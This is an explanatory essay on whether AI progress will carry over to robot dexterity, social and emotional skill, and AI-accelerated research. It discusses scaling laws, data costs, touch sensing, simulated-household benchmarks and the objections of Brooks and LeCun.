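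A robot can learn from whether its attempts succeed, but real attempts are slow. At three minutes each, a million attempts would take one robot 5.7 years, even with no time spent putting the objects back. Simulation is much faster, but a robot may learn a grip that works only because the simulated friction is wrong. Success can also be hard to judge on a real robot, because a camera might record a neatly folded shirt and miss a torn seam.

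### Do robots improve with scale?

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes how a language model's prediction error falls as a power law in its size, its training data and the computing power used. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in data reduces the error by the same fraction, which is about 21% if the exponent is 0.1 (1 − 10^−0.1).

Robot models show similar patterns. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), success on 25 tasks rose steadily as the training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with similar trends on three types of robot. The company Generalist AI reported a power law with more than 270,000 hours of real handling data, though small models stopped improving. It published this on its blog without peer review, and measured how well the models predicted movements rather than how often robots finished a job.

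Lower prediction error may do little to improve a robot's performance. If a model predicts 99% of a movement almost perfectly but closes the gripper too early, its average error is small, but the robot still drops the cup. Robot recordings are also repetitive, so an extra hour may contain little new information. *Physical AI* adds that the usual calculations treat computing power as the only resource needed, whereas collecting robot data also takes machines, operators and time to reset the scene.

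*Teach and Grow* (2026) reports that in large experiments, collecting data with new objects and places often helped more than repeating the same conditions. An hour in each of 1,000 kitchens should be worth more than 1,000 hours in one. But varied data may not provide precision. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats variety and precision as largely separate problems and says that most efforts to scale robot learning have aimed at variety.

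Robots still have far less data than language models. In 2024, Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take about 750 million hours, some 2,800 times the length of Generalist AI's recordings. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used just over 100,000 hours of data and explains that recording remote-controlled robots is expensive and usually covers few places and tasks.

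Money alone might close that gap. Paying people $20 an hour to record 750 million hours of movement would cost $15 billion, plus equipment, which the largest technology companies could afford. But the number of hours may be a poor measure of what robots lack. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, a seventeenth of Generalist AI's total, yet no robot has shown a comparable range of physical skills. The child's experience is more varied, she can feel what she touches, and her brain may learn more from each hour.

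Developers are trying several cheaper sources:

- **Human video** is plentiful and shows many homes and objects. Figure's comparison of two versions of its software suggests that it helps a great deal. But video doesn't record how hard a hand squeezes, and a robot's hand may not be able to copy the movement.
- **Simulation** provides almost unlimited practice, but mostly for skills such as walking that are easy to simulate.
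- **Learned world models** are networks that predict what will happen after a movement, so a robot can compare possible actions before it moves. *RoboJEPA* (2026) fits scaling laws to such models. It measures their prediction error, so its curves can't show how many more chores a robot would complete.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Text and pictures were already online when companies began training language models, but Brooks points out in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* that robot companies have to pay people to produce their data. In a later essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that these companies are also recording the wrong data. People handle objects largely by touch, he says, and engineers have no established way to capture, store and replay what a hand feels. His evidence includes a demonstration in which a woman took about four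 times as long to light a match after her fingertips were numbed.

Developers have responded mainly with results. Physical Intelligence's robots handled peanut butter and keys using cameras instead of force sensors, so a model can learn something about force from images. Figure uses touch sensors as well as cameras, which suggests that it expects cameras alone won't be enough for some tasks.

The results refute the strongest version of Brooks's claim, that robots can't learn any delicate task without touch data. They don't show that cameras are enough for ordinary housework, because the robots were slow and often failed. Some touch data is being collected, and Brooks himself mentions gloves that sometimes record force, but no collection of touch recordings is remotely comparable to the internet's supply of pictures.

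### Does social and emotional skill grow with the models?

Lv and colleagues claim that emotional skill doesn't grow evenly with a model's size or general intelligence. Their test, FACET, covered only models from 2025, so it can't show how emotional skill changes from one generation to the next. It also can't isolate the effect of size, because the models came from different companies and were trained differently.

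The household simulation LUDIUS covers a longer period, from GPT-4o in 2024 to GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Astra's pass rate was much higher, partly because it used the robot's commands properly, but Astra also attempted an appropriate response in 89% of episodes, compared with 53% for GPT-4o.

Kim and colleagues tested open models that help separate the effect of size from that of generation. Qwen3.8, with 27 billion parameters, passed 60.5% of episodes, while the older Qwen3.5, with 397 billion, passed 33.7%. The gap was smaller, about 68% to 60%, when the models were scored on whether they aimed at the right response. Size therefore isn't what matters most, as Lv and colleagues say, but newer training seems to improve both social judgement and the use of commands.

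Targeted training also helped. After Kim and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on social situations, its pass rate rose from 26.8% to 52.9%. Its rate of aiming correctly rose less, from about 57% to 66%, and fell from 60% to 55% in the safety episodes, so the training didn't improve judgement everywhere.

Stronger models also had less trouble with the hardest social skills. Qwen3.8 scored 34 points lower on five skills, including theory of mind and negotiation, than on the other ten, while the difference for Claude Fable 5.2 was under seven points. This is fairly good evidence that general progress also improves social judgement, at least in simulated homes. LUDIUS is much weaker evidence about emotional skill, because only one of its 15 skills is supporting someone who is upset.

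### Could AI researchers solve robotics?

AI could also gain physical ability indirectly, by speeding up robotics research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive work grows more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow much faster. In robotics, AI could write better simulators, design robot hands, label video and run many more experiments in software.

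There is some evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation at the company. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that test scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI and saw no sign of a major bottleneck ahead.

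Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that the estimate is based on scores from well-specified tests. Naam cites two economists who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the change, although METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

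Anthropic's employees said that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, a far larger increase than the one in the pace of progress. Self-reports like these may be exaggerated, but slow steps can also hold back a project whose other steps have become very fast. If a fraction *p* of the work can't go any faster and AI makes the rest 12 times as fast, the whole project speeds up by:

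1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/12)

If building, testing and repairing robots take 60% of a project's time, the project goes only about 1.6 times as fast. If better simulators cut that share to 20%, it goes 3.75 times as fast. Much of the case for this indirect route therefore depends on how far simulation can replace physical trials.

Companies can also run trials in parallel. A thousand robots could make a million three-minute attempts in about two days, but somebody has to build and maintain the robots and reset their surroundings. Some trials are too dangerous to run freely in homes. Second Thoughts notes that a driverless car in trouble can pull over, while a household robot that freezes might leave something on the stove or trip the person it is helping.

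Hardware adds delays that better software can't remove. Engineers have to wear out a touch sensor to learn whether it survives a year of heavy use, although a machine can speed this up. Manufacturing could also delay the embodied milestone. One capable robot would be enough to reach it, but developers might need thousands of robots to collect the data for that one.

If robots become capable in this way, AI will have become very good at research first. But it might not reach the full expert milestone first, because an AI could transform robotics while still making too many mistakes to replace a tax adviser.

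### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. In talks he has compared their training text with what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and her optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second, so she has taken in about 10^14 bytes through sight alone. The largest language models have been trained on about the same amount of data. He concludes that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world.

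LeCun also argues that a model that writes one word at a time will drift into error. If each step has a 0.1% chance of an unrecoverable error, a 5,000-step answer has less than a 1% chance of being right (0.999^5000). He prefers systems that plan by predicting the consequences of actions. RoboJEPA belongs to a family of such designs that he proposed in 2022.

The best answer to the argument about errors is that reasoning models can notice a wrong step and go back. They now solve research-level mathematics problems that need long chains of steps. Developers also train the leading models on pictures and other data, so "language model" no longer means a system trained only on text.

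The argument about the physical world is stronger. Physical Intelligence's model never completed a task without earlier robot training. LeCun may therefore be right that language models won't reach human-level intelligence in his broad sense, but wrong if he means that they can't match experts at mental work. People who expect expert thinking to arrive before capable robots largely agree with him on the first point.

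### Where the trend leads for each ability

**Expert cognitive performance.** The present trend has already brought AI to expert level on well-specified problems in mathematics. It will probably extend to whole professions, because AI also seems to be improving at work that a program can't check, as rising Remote Labor Index scores suggest. METR's chart can't show when AI will do professional work dependably, because that work requires success rates far above 80% and clients don't always explain what they want.

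**Embodied ability.** Robots can already run well with current methods. To match an ordinary adult at housework, they will probably need new data, especially from varied homes and touch. Companies are starting to collect both, but no published scaling law shows how much data robots will need.

**Social ability.** The trend has brought models to the level of ordinary adults at persuading strangers by text. It appears to be bringing further gains, since newer models handle simulated households much better than older ones. No one can judge how close models are to human ability in groups until people take the same tests.

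**Emotional ability.** Nobody can yet judge whether scaling and reasoning trends lead to this ability. Written tests show that models know a lot about emotions, but researchers haven't compared several generations of models in the same conversations with upset people. Developers may also need a new training signal, such as how people are doing weeks later, because ratings given right after a reply can reward the wrong kind of comfort.
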